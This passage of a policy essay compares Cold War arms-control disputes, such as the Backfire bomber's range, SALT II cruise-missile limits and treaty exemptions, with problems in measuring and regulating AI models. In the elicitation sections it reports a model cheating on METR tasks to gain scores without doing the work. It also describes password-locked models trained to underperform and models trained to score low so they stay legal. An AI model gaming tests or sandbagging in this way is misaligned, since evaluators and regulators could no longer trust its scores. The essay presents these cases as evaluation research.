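| CIA and State Department | 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles (6,500 to 7,700 km) | Marginal |
| Air Force | 5,400 nautical miles (10,000 km) | Significant |

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) shared the Air Force's judgement. In 1977 two newspaper columnists described a classified DIA-sponsored study in which a Backfire refuelled in flight had 8% more range than the most advanced B-52, America's main heavy bomber. The comparison means little unless the B-52 was also refuelled in flight.

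Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, argued that the production model's wider wing gave it more range. CIA analysts cited an unpublished NASA study to argue that the wing also caused more drag, which cancelled the benefit. Keegan had a stronger argument about the refuelling probe, a pipe on the nose for taking fuel from a tanker, because every Backfire that American intelligence had seen up to then carried one. But the Soviet Union had few tankers, and the CIA saw no sign that it was building more. A Navy intelligence officer wrote in an internal memo that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

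Each side accused the other of bad faith. An August 1976 press column, preserved as the CIA's *Reckless Concession* (1976), called the low estimate "politically convenient" for an administration that wanted to give way to Moscow. It also claimed that the CIA had cut the range by about half, but the CIA's range in the December estimate was between 65% and 77% of the Air Force's. On the other side, the McDonnell Douglas engineer told Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the company's contract for F-15 fighters unless its analysts changed their numbers. That story is second-hand, though it fits with how strongly Keegan felt.

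Murmansk, where the Soviet navy based some of its Backfires, is about 6,500 km from New York in a straight line. At the CIA's figures, a Backfire could just reach New York, but would then run out of fuel over the Atlantic or the eastern United States. It could fly on to Cuba, a total of about 8,600 km, only at the Air Force's figure. It could not return to Murmansk without refuelling under either estimate. The dispute over fuel tanks and wings therefore mattered only if negotiators first accepted that the ability to make a one-way attack was enough to classify a bomber as heavy.

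They hadn't agreed on a threshold either. According to the Heritage Foundation paper, a heavy bomber was commonly understood to be one that could fly about 6,000 km without refuelling. By that standard, even the CIA's lowest range estimate made the Backfire a heavy bomber, although the agency's estimate was the main technical argument for leaving it out.

### Kissinger asks for the flight profile

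In January 1976 Kissinger went to Moscow to settle the matter with Brezhnev. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* relayed his account of an early session to Ford. Brezhnev gave an official radius of 2,200 km, and Kissinger interrupted to ask what altitude and speed it assumed. General Mikhail Kozlov, of the Soviet General Staff, replied that it was for a flight at 10,000 metres with maximum load. He said it might be 2,400 km at 15,000 metres and below the speed of sound.

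Kissinger tried again that evening. According to his *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President’s Assistant*, he asked which flight profile the figure assumed and what the range would be if the plane stayed high and subsonic all the way. Kozlov only repeated the "official" guarantee of a maximum operational radius of 2,200 to 2,400 km.

A radius of 2,400 km corresponds to a range of about 4,800 km, far below even the CIA's lowest estimate. A full load of weapons shortens the flight, and air forces normally hold back fuel for combat and emergencies when they work out a radius. Croker's data sheet gives more than 2,500 nautical miles, or 4,600 km, for a high-altitude mission, and the 1975 estimates give 6,000. Kozlov's figure may well have been accurate for a heavily loaded bomber attacking Europe, but Kissinger needed to know how far a lightly loaded one could go towards America.

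Kissinger made a questionable comparison of his own at the same meeting. He said the Backfire's 2,200 to 2,400 km was close to the 2,500 km limit that the United States proposed for cruise missiles on ships, which he was also negotiating. But the Soviet figure was a radius, the distance the bomber could fly and still return, while the American figure was a one-way range. Measured the same way, the bomber could fly almost twice as far as the proposed limit for the missiles.

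Since the two sides couldn't agree on the range, Kissinger offered to limit the number of aircraft instead, to 275 by the end of 1982, outside the main ceiling. Brezhnev didn't reject the idea outright that evening, but the Soviet side still maintained that the Backfire wasn't strategic. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Kissinger that the Politburo would never agree to count the plane, because someone had persuaded the leadership that it was a weapon for targets on the Soviet Union's periphery.

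### American tankers and American aircraft in Europe

The best American argument was that a refuelled Backfire could reach the United States by every estimate, but American negotiators were reluctant to make it. Croker explains that Washington gave them figures for unrefuelled flight because American bombers depended heavily on tankers, and it wanted to keep the tanker fleet out of the talks. The United States thus weakened its case against the Backfire to avoid having its own aircraft judged on their refuelled range.

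The Soviet Union's larger counter-argument was that a weapon is strategic if it can hit the other country's homeland, wherever it takes off from. Its negotiators had used this definition since the talks began in 1969. Under it, the ceiling would cover the American fighter-bombers based in Europe and Asia and on aircraft carriers, which the negotiators called forward-based systems. The American definition required intercontinental range, so it left those planes out, although a bomb dropped on a Soviet city by a plane from England does as much damage as one dropped by a plane from Nebraska.

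The United States had bases close to the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable near the United States, so a definition based on range favoured the Americans, as their officials knew. Croker records the State Department's view that the Backfire was no more effective than the more numerous American aircraft in Europe, and that the United States would lose far more than it gained by reopening the question. Pentagon officials also thought that geography would force Moscow to insist on including those aircraft if the Backfire counted. The Heritage Foundation paper reports a widespread belief that the Ford administration had decided to exempt the Backfire to get Moscow to drop its demand.

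American negotiators answered that their planes in Europe offset the larger ground forces of the Soviet Union and its allies, so cutting the planes without cutting those forces would upset the balance. That was a reasonable military argument, but it had nothing to do with whether the planes could reach Moscow. The Soviet definition also had a gap, since it covered weapons that could hit the American or Soviet homeland but not those that could hit only America's allies. Soviet missiles and bombers aimed at West Germany therefore did not count. Europeans noticed, and Croker quotes one bitter summary: "while a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans."

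### The settlement of 1979

In the end the two governments kept the Backfire out of the ceiling and dealt with it in a separate statement. On 16 June 1979, at the Vienna summit, Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a text that described the plane as a medium bomber. In it, the Soviet Union promised not to increase the plane's radius of action so that it could strike American territory, not to give it that ability by refuelling in flight, and not to raise its production rate above the current level.

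Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the present rate was 30 a year. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, and the argument ran into the next day before Brezhnev gave in and confirmed the number. The United States formally replied that it was entering into the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to it. Carter also stated that any significant improvement in range or payload would break the promise, and the Soviet side responded that American interpretations didn't bind it.

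The statement gave no figure for range and no test conditions. Its term "radius of action" still settled one condition in Moscow's favour, because it assumes that the crew flies home, so a Backfire that could already reach New York one way did not break the promise. American senators complained that Brezhnev was promising not to give the plane an ability it already had, and pointed out that the first production models carried refuelling probes. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half of one. Under that rule, 400 Backfires would have counted as 300 delivery vehicles and the 75 American planes as about 38. The full Senate never voted on the treaty.

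The promise about production was much easier to check. American photo analysts later estimated that the factory had built 30.5 Backfires in the year to July 1983. But an estimate of range could go out of date as soon as the designers changed the plane. In the CIA memo *Backfire* (1979), the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, asked his staff about evidence of new configurations, after questions in Congress had implied that these would extend the plane's range.

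Later information mostly supported the CIA. In 1992 Sweetman saw a fact sheet from the plane's manufacturer that gave its fuel load as 54 tonnes, within 8% of his calculation. The Space Review puts the actual range at 3,700 nautical miles, close to the bottom of the CIA's estimate, whereas the Air Force's estimate was 46% too high. The Soviet Union didn't build the tankers that a transatlantic attack would have required, and it assigned many Backfires to hunting American aircraft carriers. But The Space Review doesn't give the payload or flight profile for the 3,700 miles, so the conditions behind this "actual" range are unstated too. The figure shows that the Air Force misjudged the aircraft, but it doesn't settle whether a plane that could reach New York only on a one-way flight should have counted as a heavy bomber.

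### How conditions change an AI model's score

An AI model's performance depends on test conditions too, and recent results suggest that the differences can be much larger. METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". It gives the model tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

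The model was the same in each case, but METR used different rules to score the attempts in which it cheated by getting the score without doing the task as intended. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. Without cheating, it solves three and fails three, and it cheats on the other four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the evaluators discard the four attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and well within it under the last.

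Each rule has a sensible defence. A model that cheats hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the result as a success would overstate its ability, and counting it as a failure might understate it. If the test is meant to measure danger, finding an unexpected way to get a high score is itself a worrying skill.

METR didn't consider the June figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the result isn't evidence that the model could do 270 hours of skilled work. But a treaty with a 40-hour threshold would have to use one of these numbers, and the choice of scoring rule would decide whether the model was legal. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the Air Force's estimate for the Backfire was about one and a half times the CIA's.

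A second result concerns the software around the model. A language model only produces text, so evaluators connect it to a harness, a program that gives it the task, carries out its actions and returns the results. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also controls which earlier parts of a long task stay in the model's input.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, whose puzzles were also used for the two o3 scores, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for models from every company. On the same day it scored 99.9% on another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the text it can see. ARC Prize treats the first score as the one for comparing models. That makes sense, because otherwise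 a developer's software could be mistaken for a better model. The second score seems more relevant for judging what a system could do when its owner runs it.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to draw out the most a model can do. They can write better instructions, give the model a web browser or specialist software, let it reason for longer, or train it further on tasks like those in the test. They can also switch off its safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it.

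Even the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% chance of succeeding on one try has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually tell which attempt worked, so the higher figure may be the right one there. The lower figure is probably closer for advice on making a pathogen, because a failed attempt may waste months in a laboratory.

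No governments have yet negotiated over elicitation, but it's easy to see how each would argue. A state that wanted its own models to stay below a threshold would ask for tests of the product as people use it, with safeguards on and ordinary tools. It would call any other test artificial, much as Soviet negotiators argued from the Backfire's official mission. The same state would demand that its rival's models be tested in the worst case, without safeguards and on the best available harness, because a government could run its own model that way. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly argued that the Backfire should count because of what it could do, whatever Moscow intended.

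A treaty would apply one rule to both sides, so a negotiator would look for a rule that happens to affect them differently. Suppose one country's leading developer keeps its model on its own servers, while the other's publishes its model's weights, as several Chinese companies do. Suppose also that a treaty restricts models that score above 50 (an invented figure) on a test of dangerous skills.

| Test conditions | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
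|---|---|---|
| As released, safeguards on | 35 | 40 |
| With any changes an outside user could make | 35 | 60 |
| With safeguards removed by the evaluators | 70 | 60 |

Neither model exceeds the threshold under the first rule, and both do under the third. Under the second, only the published model does, because outsiders can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The government of the hosted model's developer would have every reason to prefer the second rule. It could also defend that rule honestly, since outsiders can misuse published weights in ways that hosting prevents. But the rule leaves out what that government could do with its own model, just as the American delegation's figures left out tankers.

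The result also depends on who does the elicitation. The developer knows the model best but has the least reason to try hard. A rival's experts would try very hard, but they would need access to the model and probably the right to train it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. This is encouraging for an inspector who has the weights and can show the model what a good answer looks like. An inspector who can only send questions through a website would be in a much weaker position, closer to Kissinger's with General Kozlov.

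### Fixing the conditions in advance

Before anyone runs a test, the parties could agree in writing on the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the amount of computation, the state of the safeguards and the treatment of cheating. The negotiators of the 1970s could likewise have defined a bomber's range as the distance it flies one way, without refuelling, at its most efficient speed and altitude, with a standard weight of weapons. The Americans still wouldn't have known how much fuel a Backfire carried, but the two governments would have known whether they were arguing about the facts or the definition.

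Agreeing on test conditions early also makes it harder to choose them for the results they would produce, especially if the parties do so before they know how their next models will score. A common test can be useful without predicting every use of a model. Car buyers, for example, compare fuel economy figures from a standard test even though few people drive as the cars are driven in the test.

But AI models change much faster than bombers. If a treaty had required testing with ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra's official score would be 62.7% even though OpenAI's own software could raise it to nearly 100%. Such gaps are common. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed methods for improving a finished model, including better instructions, tools and further training. Most of them helped more than a fivefold increase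 in training compute would have, and the further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. So a developer could pass the agreed test and then improve the model cheaply, just as a Soviet designer could have added fuel tanks to a Backfire after the Americans had estimated its range.

Fixed tests of AI models also become less useful over time. Once developers know the tasks, they can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score keeps it legal. The tasks can also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models, as METR's did above 16 hours. A fixed test of an aircraft's range doesn't become too easy, because there is always more distance to fly.

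The parties could agree to update the conditions every year, but they would then be negotiating each update knowing the latest scores. A state whose models fell just under the threshold would have a strong reason to argue that the old harness was adequate. If updates needed everyone's consent, that state could block them. If a majority or an expert body could impose updates, a government would be accepting a limit that others could in effect tighten after it had signed.

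## Where the line is drawn and what stays outside it: cruise missile range and AI exemptions

Once the parties agree on test conditions, they still have to choose a threshold, which helps the side whose weapons fall just below it. SALT II, signed in 1979, set the threshold for cruise missiles at a range of 600 km. The Soviet navy's main cruise missiles could fly about 550 km, while the ones the United States was developing could fly several times as far.

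A cruise missile is a small unmanned jet aircraft with a warhead. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on ballistic missiles for long-range nuclear attack, but in 1972 the United States began work on a new kind of cruise missile. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) describes a weapon that flew below 200 feet, reflected about as much radar energy as a seagull, and corrected its course by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored map of heights. It fitted into a submarine's torpedo tube, and nobody could reliably tell its range from the outside.

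### Where the 600 km came from

The 600 km figure dates from the Vladivostok summit of November 1974. Soon afterwards, Kissinger told reporters that airborne missiles with a longer range than this would count individually towards the new ceiling. The Soviet Union understood this to include cruise missiles, but the United States insisted that it meant only ballistic ones. Huisken thinks the Soviet reading was right, because the United States was developing a long-range cruise missile for its bombers and had no plans for a ballistic one.

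The line began as a rule about bombers, and the Soviet Union then tried to extend it to ships, submarines and launchers on land. In September 1975 the United States proposed a line between 1,500 and 2,000 km, but the Soviet Union preferred 600 km. By January 1976, Kissinger reported from Moscow, the two sides agreed about submarines but not about surface ships, where he wanted to allow ranges of up to 2,500 km on 25 ships. Gromyko then claimed that his side had always assumed a ban would cover every land-based missile above 600 km, while Kissinger had thought it would cover only those of intercontinental range.

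### Whose missiles fell below the line

The Soviet naval ranges in the table come from an article Edward Lacey wrote for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s. The other ranges are Huisken's.

| Missile | Launched from | Status in 1979 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-N-12 | Ships and submarines | In service | 550 km |
| Soviet SS-N-19 | Ships and submarines | In development | 550 km |
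| Soviet AS-3 | Bombers | In service | Above 600 km |
| New Soviet missile | Bombers | In testing | About 1,200 km |
| American Tomahawk | Submarines and ships | In development | About 3,700 km |
| American ground-launched version | Trucks | In development | About 2,800 km |
| American air-launched missile | Bombers | In development | A little over 2,500 km |

At sea, the range threshold did leave out the Soviet missiles and cover the American ones, even when both were meant for attacking ships. The US Navy wanted a non-nuclear anti-ship missile with a range of up to 740 km, which would have been over the threshold, while the Soviet anti-ship missiles were under it. American negotiators had tried to exempt non-nuclear missiles but gave up in December 1978. Huisken explains that they didn't want to let the Soviet Union arm its Backfire bombers with nuclear missiles disguised as conventional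 ones.

The 600 km line also covered Soviet air-launched missiles, at least on paper. The new missile's range was well above it, and the treaty counted any type of bomber equipped with such a missile as a heavy bomber. The Backfire would therefore count as one if it carried the new missile, a restriction the United States hadn't obtained by arguing about the plane's own range. Huisken puts the range of the older AS-3 above 600 km too, but the official tally of forces that the two governments exchanged at the signing listed no Soviet bombers equipped with missiles above the line. Either the Western estimate was too high or the American negotiators didn't press the point.

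It's harder to show that anyone chose 600 km for this effect. Any line between 550 and 3,700 km would have divided the two navies' missiles the same way. The choice between 600 km and the American figure of up to 2,000 km mattered more for shorter-range missiles that the United States might build instead. A 2,000 km missile launched from West Germany could reach Moscow, but a 600 km missile could hardly reach the Soviet Union.

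A lower line would have hurt the Soviet navy. Lacey wrote that there was "nothing sacred" about 600 km and considered banning nuclear missiles at sea with a range above 300 km. This would have covered some Soviet anti-ship missiles as well as the nuclear Tomahawk. But it would also have left the US Navy with the longest-range anti-ship missiles, because its own were non-nuclear and therefore exempt. Lacey acknowledged this advantage, which would have favoured his own side about as much as the 600 km line favoured the Soviet Union.

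Geography made the line even more one-sided. New York, Washington and Los Angeles are on or near the coast, well within 600 km of a submarine in the open ocean. Moscow is about 630 km from Leningrad, at the far end of the Gulf of Finland, so a missile just under the limit could not reach it from any sea. Huisken considers the threat from Soviet naval cruise missiles marginal, and the Soviet navy intended them mainly for use against ships, but missiles with that range could still reach American coastal cities.

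### Measuring a route with turns in it

*SALT II* (1979) defines a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it can cover in its "standard design mode", "flying until fuel exhaustion", measured by projecting the flight path onto the Earth's surface. The definition avoids the confusion over the Backfire's radius because it assumes a one-way flight with no fuel in reserve. But it doesn't explain what a missile's standard mode is, and a missile that can fly either high or low has a different range at each altitude.

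The projection ignores climbs and dives but includes every turn. Suppose a missile flies 300 km east and then 400 km north to avoid a line of radars. Its target is 500 km from the launch point in a straight line, but the missile needs fuel for 700 km. This missile is over the limit under the treaty's definition, though it would be under the limit if range meant the straight-line distance to the target.

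The new American missiles depended on such detours. When the two sides were discussing a 2,500 km limit for air-launched missiles, the United States argued that it should be measured in a straight line from launch point to target. Huisken reports that the Pentagon wanted to allow enough fuel for 3,750 km, to leave room for turns, while the American arms control agency thought 3,250 km was enough. These were allowances of 50% and 30% over the straight-line distance. With the same allowances, a missile that could fly only 600 km would reach targets 400 to 460 km away. A Soviet missile crossing open water towards a ship has no hills or radar stations to avoid, so it can use nearly all of its 550 km. The definition adopted in 1979 therefore favoured the Soviet missiles, although it is also the more natural definition of range.

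The dispute stopped mattering for air-launched missiles because Moscow dropped the upper limit on range. In September 1978 Gromyko reportedly told the Americans, "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like."

### Different rules for air, sea and land

The final agreement set different rules for the same kind of missile depending on where it was launched from. The rules for missiles launched from sea and land were in a separate *Protocol* (1979) to the treaty, which was due to expire four years before the main text.

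| Launched from | Rule for missiles with a range above 600 km | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | Allowed, but each bomber equipped with them counts towards a ceiling it shares with multiple-warhead missiles | End of 1985 |
| Ships and submarines | Testing allowed, deployment banned | End of 1981 |
| Launchers on land | Testing allowed, deployment banned | End of 1981 |

The United States gained a lot from this arrangement. It could build the air-launched missile it wanted most, with no limit on range, and put it on up to 120 bombers without having to reduce its multiple-warhead missiles, though the treaty capped the average number of missiles per bomber. It gave up very little under the Protocol. Christman, an American officer who defended the treaty in *The Selling of SALT* (1979), points out that the sea- and ground-launched missiles wouldn't be ready until after the ban had expired.

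The Soviet Union gained more in precedent than in weapons. It had persuaded the United States to count bombers that carried cruise missiles, which Washington had at first wanted to keep out of the talks, and to accept that the other versions could properly be limited. It also expected to extend the Protocol, which worried Western Europeans because NATO wanted ground-launched cruise missiles to balance the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe that the Protocol didn't restrict. Christman shared some of this concern. The negotiators had agreed in writing what would happen to mobile ballistic missiles when the Protocol ended, but not to cruise missiles.

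Huisken mentions another possible Soviet motive, which Kissinger suggested. A cruise missile would take five to ten hours to reach its target after the order to attack, so it was useful for retaliation but poor for a surprise attack. Moscow may have been happy to see the Americans spend money on cruise missiles instead of faster weapons.

The Senate never voted on the treaty, so neither it nor the Protocol took legal effect. The United States deployed ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe from 1983 and nuclear Tomahawks at sea from 1984. The Soviet Union developed long-range naval cruise missiles, and the 600 km limit would have covered those too.

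SALT II also exempted particular weapons. It left out 177 old, partly dismantled American missile launchers and the Soviet Tu-142, an anti-submarine aircraft based on the Tu-95 heavy bomber, as long as the Tu-142 stayed in its current configuration. The Soviet Union could keep 31 bombers that it used as tankers, but within six months it had to give them visible differences showing that they couldn't carry out a bombing mission. The United States could check for those differences by satellite, which would have made it hard to turn the tankers back into bombers secretly.

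### Army divisions that joined the navy

A state can also move weapons into an exempt category. Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, and allowed no single country more than 13,300 tanks there. Naval forces were exempt because the negotiators had agreed at the start not to deal with them.

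Around the time of the signing, the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to its navy. It then claimed that their equipment, along with that of its existing naval infantry and coastal defence units, fell outside the limits, although the equipment was the same and still on land in Europe. The other 21 signatories rejected the claim, pointing out that the treaty covered all equipment of the listed types in the area, apart from a few explicit exceptions. These included equipment awaiting export or in museums, but not the equipment of naval infantry.

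The Soviet reading had some basis, since everyone had agreed to leave navies out. But the negotiators had meant to exclude only ships and the aircraft that flew from them, and the timing of the transfers made the claim look like an excuse. If the others had accepted it, any government could have exempted as many divisions as it liked by ordering them transferred to its navy.

The United States held up ratification for about seven months, until the matter was resolved. In June 1991 the Soviet government made a binding commitment in Vienna. The naval units could keep their 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, but the Soviet Union would cut its other forces by the same amounts to stay within the limits. The tanks were 7% of the most that one country could hold. The other signatories got the numbers they thought they had signed for, without Moscow having to admit that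 its reading was wrong.

### Chips built to fit under the line

The clearest AI example of designing to a threshold comes from American export rules for chips. Nvidia, an American company, wanted to keep selling to China, so it designed chips that the rules allowed. The United States imposed the rules without China's agreement, so this example shows how a manufacturer responds to a threshold but not how rivals would bargain over one.

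The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that reached both of two thresholds. One was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The other was a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second for its links to other chips.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed, GB per second | Memory speed, TB per second |
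|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for China | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia slowed the links between chips and left performance, as the government measured it, unchanged. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train a model together, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

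In October 2023 the government closed this gap by requiring licences for the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal summary, explains that the new rule replaced link speed with performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. The rule also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters had to report before shipping.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its processing performance was 2,368, about 1% below one of the grey zone's boundaries of 2,400, and its density was also under the relevant limit. On the government's scale it had only 15% of the H100's performance, but the rule did not count memory speed, and the H20's memory was about a fifth faster than the H100's. When a model generates an answer, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and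 again. So the H20 was poor for training but good for running models, which became more valuable as reasoning models spread.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. That summer it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell the much more powerful H200, within limits that for the first time included memory speed.

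A government that imposes a rule can keep moving the line in this way, but a party to a treaty might be able to block each change.

### The curbs of November 2026

For years the American rules mainly covered the delivery of chips, so Chinese companies could often use controlled chips legally by renting them in other countries. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as a top customer of several American cloud companies and pointed to the rapid growth of data centres in Malaysia.

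A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

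At the usual efficiency of about 40%, 750 H100s perform nearly $10^{25}$ operations in a year, which is close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They could complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months. The new limit is therefore well below the scale of today's largest projects, but it still allows serious work.

The drafters tried to stop customers from splitting a large order into small ones. The limit applies to the combined total across "linked" data centres. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) explains that these include sites that share resources or balance their workloads. Sites without such links apparently count separately, so a company could rent 700 chips at each of several sites. That would be awkward for training one large model but adequate for running many copies of a finished one.

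The exemptions are more one-sided than the threshold. Supplying these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Katten notes that these exempt recipients only have to report monthly. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, though Washington can defend it on the grounds that it has more power to investigate and punish those companies.

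Another exemption covers systems that recommend products or videos, as long as they don't generate content. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) calls it narrow and says companies must make a submission to the government to use it. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and the same chips could be used to train a language model the next day. Existing data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get licences.

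CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Because the rule was imposed rather than negotiated, Beijing could object only from outside. In a negotiation, it would presumably have asked for an exemption for its own companies or for the removal of the American exemption.

### Military systems

No rival governments have negotiated exemptions from AI limits, but the EU AI Act shows what such exemptions could look like. It is only a partial guide to a treaty, because the EU's member states and parliament agreed it among themselves and most of its duties fall on companies.

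The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are on the market or in use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" limits it, so if someone later uses a military system for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use.

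In a treaty between rivals, the same exemption could leave uncovered the systems that most worry the other side. It would help a state that can afford separate military models or can order its developers to build them. A state whose armed forces buy the same models that companies sell to the public would gain less, because those models wouldn't be exclusively military. The United States and China both rely heavily on commercial developers, so both would need new military projects to use the exemption fully.

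Governments might find it easier to relabel existing laboratories than to build new ones. A government could place a civilian laboratory under its defence ministry, much as the Soviet Union placed army divisions under its navy. In 1991 the other signatories could at least identify the 933 tanks involved. Moving a model from a civilian to a military server leaves no such trace and requires no visible changes like those the Soviet Union had to make to its tanker aircraft.

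A treaty that exempts military systems would limit commercial AI but not the military competition. The exemption may still be necessary, because governments are unlikely to let a rival inspect their military systems and might never agree to a treaty that required it.

### Models used only inside the developer

Another possible exemption covers models that a developer hasn't released. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also describes an exception for models used purely for a company's internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is less clear how far those duties apply to a powerful model kept inside the company, because the binding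 articles mostly attach duties to models on the market.

Developers have a fair case for some exemption. A rule that applied in full from the first day of training would require safety results before there was a model to test. A model kept inside a laboratory is also available to fewer people who might misuse it.

The exemption for internal models would nevertheless favour whoever has the best unreleased model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Finke estimates that the American lead over China is also about seven months. If such delays are typical, the exemption could cover the leader's entire advantage, while the rule would apply to the follower's best released models. A developer that publishes its weights soon after training would benefit least, because publication ends the exemption.

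Internal use can also do harm. A company can use an unreleased model to write software and design experiments for the next model, so the model may do most to extend the company's lead while it is still exempt. The model could also be stolen, or cause damage through the company's own systems. A narrower exemption could cover testing but not other internal work, though inspectors would need access to the company's computers to tell the two apart.

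### Models released before a cut-off date

New rules often spare products already on the market. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and so got the two extra years, while OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, less than a week too late to qualify. For older systems in the Act's high-risk category, most duties apply only once someone significantly changes the system's design.

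The Act only delays the duties for general-purpose models. A treaty could exempt existing models permanently, and the effect would depend on how capable each side's models were on the cut-off date. Suppose a treaty forbids models that score above 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and each side's models score as follows.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Best model already released | 70 | 55 |
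| Best model planned | 85 | 70 |
| Required cut if the limit covers every model | 35 | 20 |
| Required cut if existing models are exempt | 15 | 15 |

The exemption reduces the leader's burden by 20 points and the follower's by only 5. Both sides would have ended up at 50 without it, but now the leader keeps a 15-point advantage that the follower may not close by building a better model. The treaty still looks fair because the two burdens are now equal.

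The follower would probably prefer a later date, so that it could release its next model before the limit took effect. The leader might too, if it also had a stronger model nearly ready. Both would then have a reason to hurry, and perhaps to shorten their safety tests.

The best argument for exempting existing models is that a government can't recall them once their weights are public. An exemption on these grounds would help countries whose developers publish their models. The argument is weaker for models that run only on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch those off.

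SALT II contained a small exemption of this kind. The treaty generally barred the parties from testing long-range cruise missiles on aircraft other than bombers of the permitted types, but it exempted planes they had used for such tests before 7 March 1979. This wording suited the Backfire, which the Soviet Union had been using for those tests. The exemption would have ended six months after the treaty took effect, unless the planes were visibly different from others of their type that couldn't carry the missiles.

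## How items are counted: warheads per launcher and versions of a model

When a weapon falls under a treaty, the parties still have to decide how much it counts. Warheads are hard to count because a missile's nose cone hides them from satellites. But satellites can see silos, submarines and bombers, and radar and radio receivers can follow a missile's test flights. Treaty drafters have therefore often assigned a number of warheads to each launcher or bomber instead of counting its real load. The assigned number can be well above or below the real one, and the error may differ between the two sides.

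### The SALT II type rule

Under SALT II, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, without inspections on the ground. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* bans deliberate concealment. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets, and no more than 820 of these launchers could be on land.

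The agreed statements printed with the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) include a type rule for deciding which launchers counted. A missile type counted as multiple-warhead if its owner had ever flight-tested it with two or more independently targeted warheads, even if it had also flown with only one. A launcher counted if any launcher of its type had held or fired such a missile, so one test could reclassify every silo of the same design.

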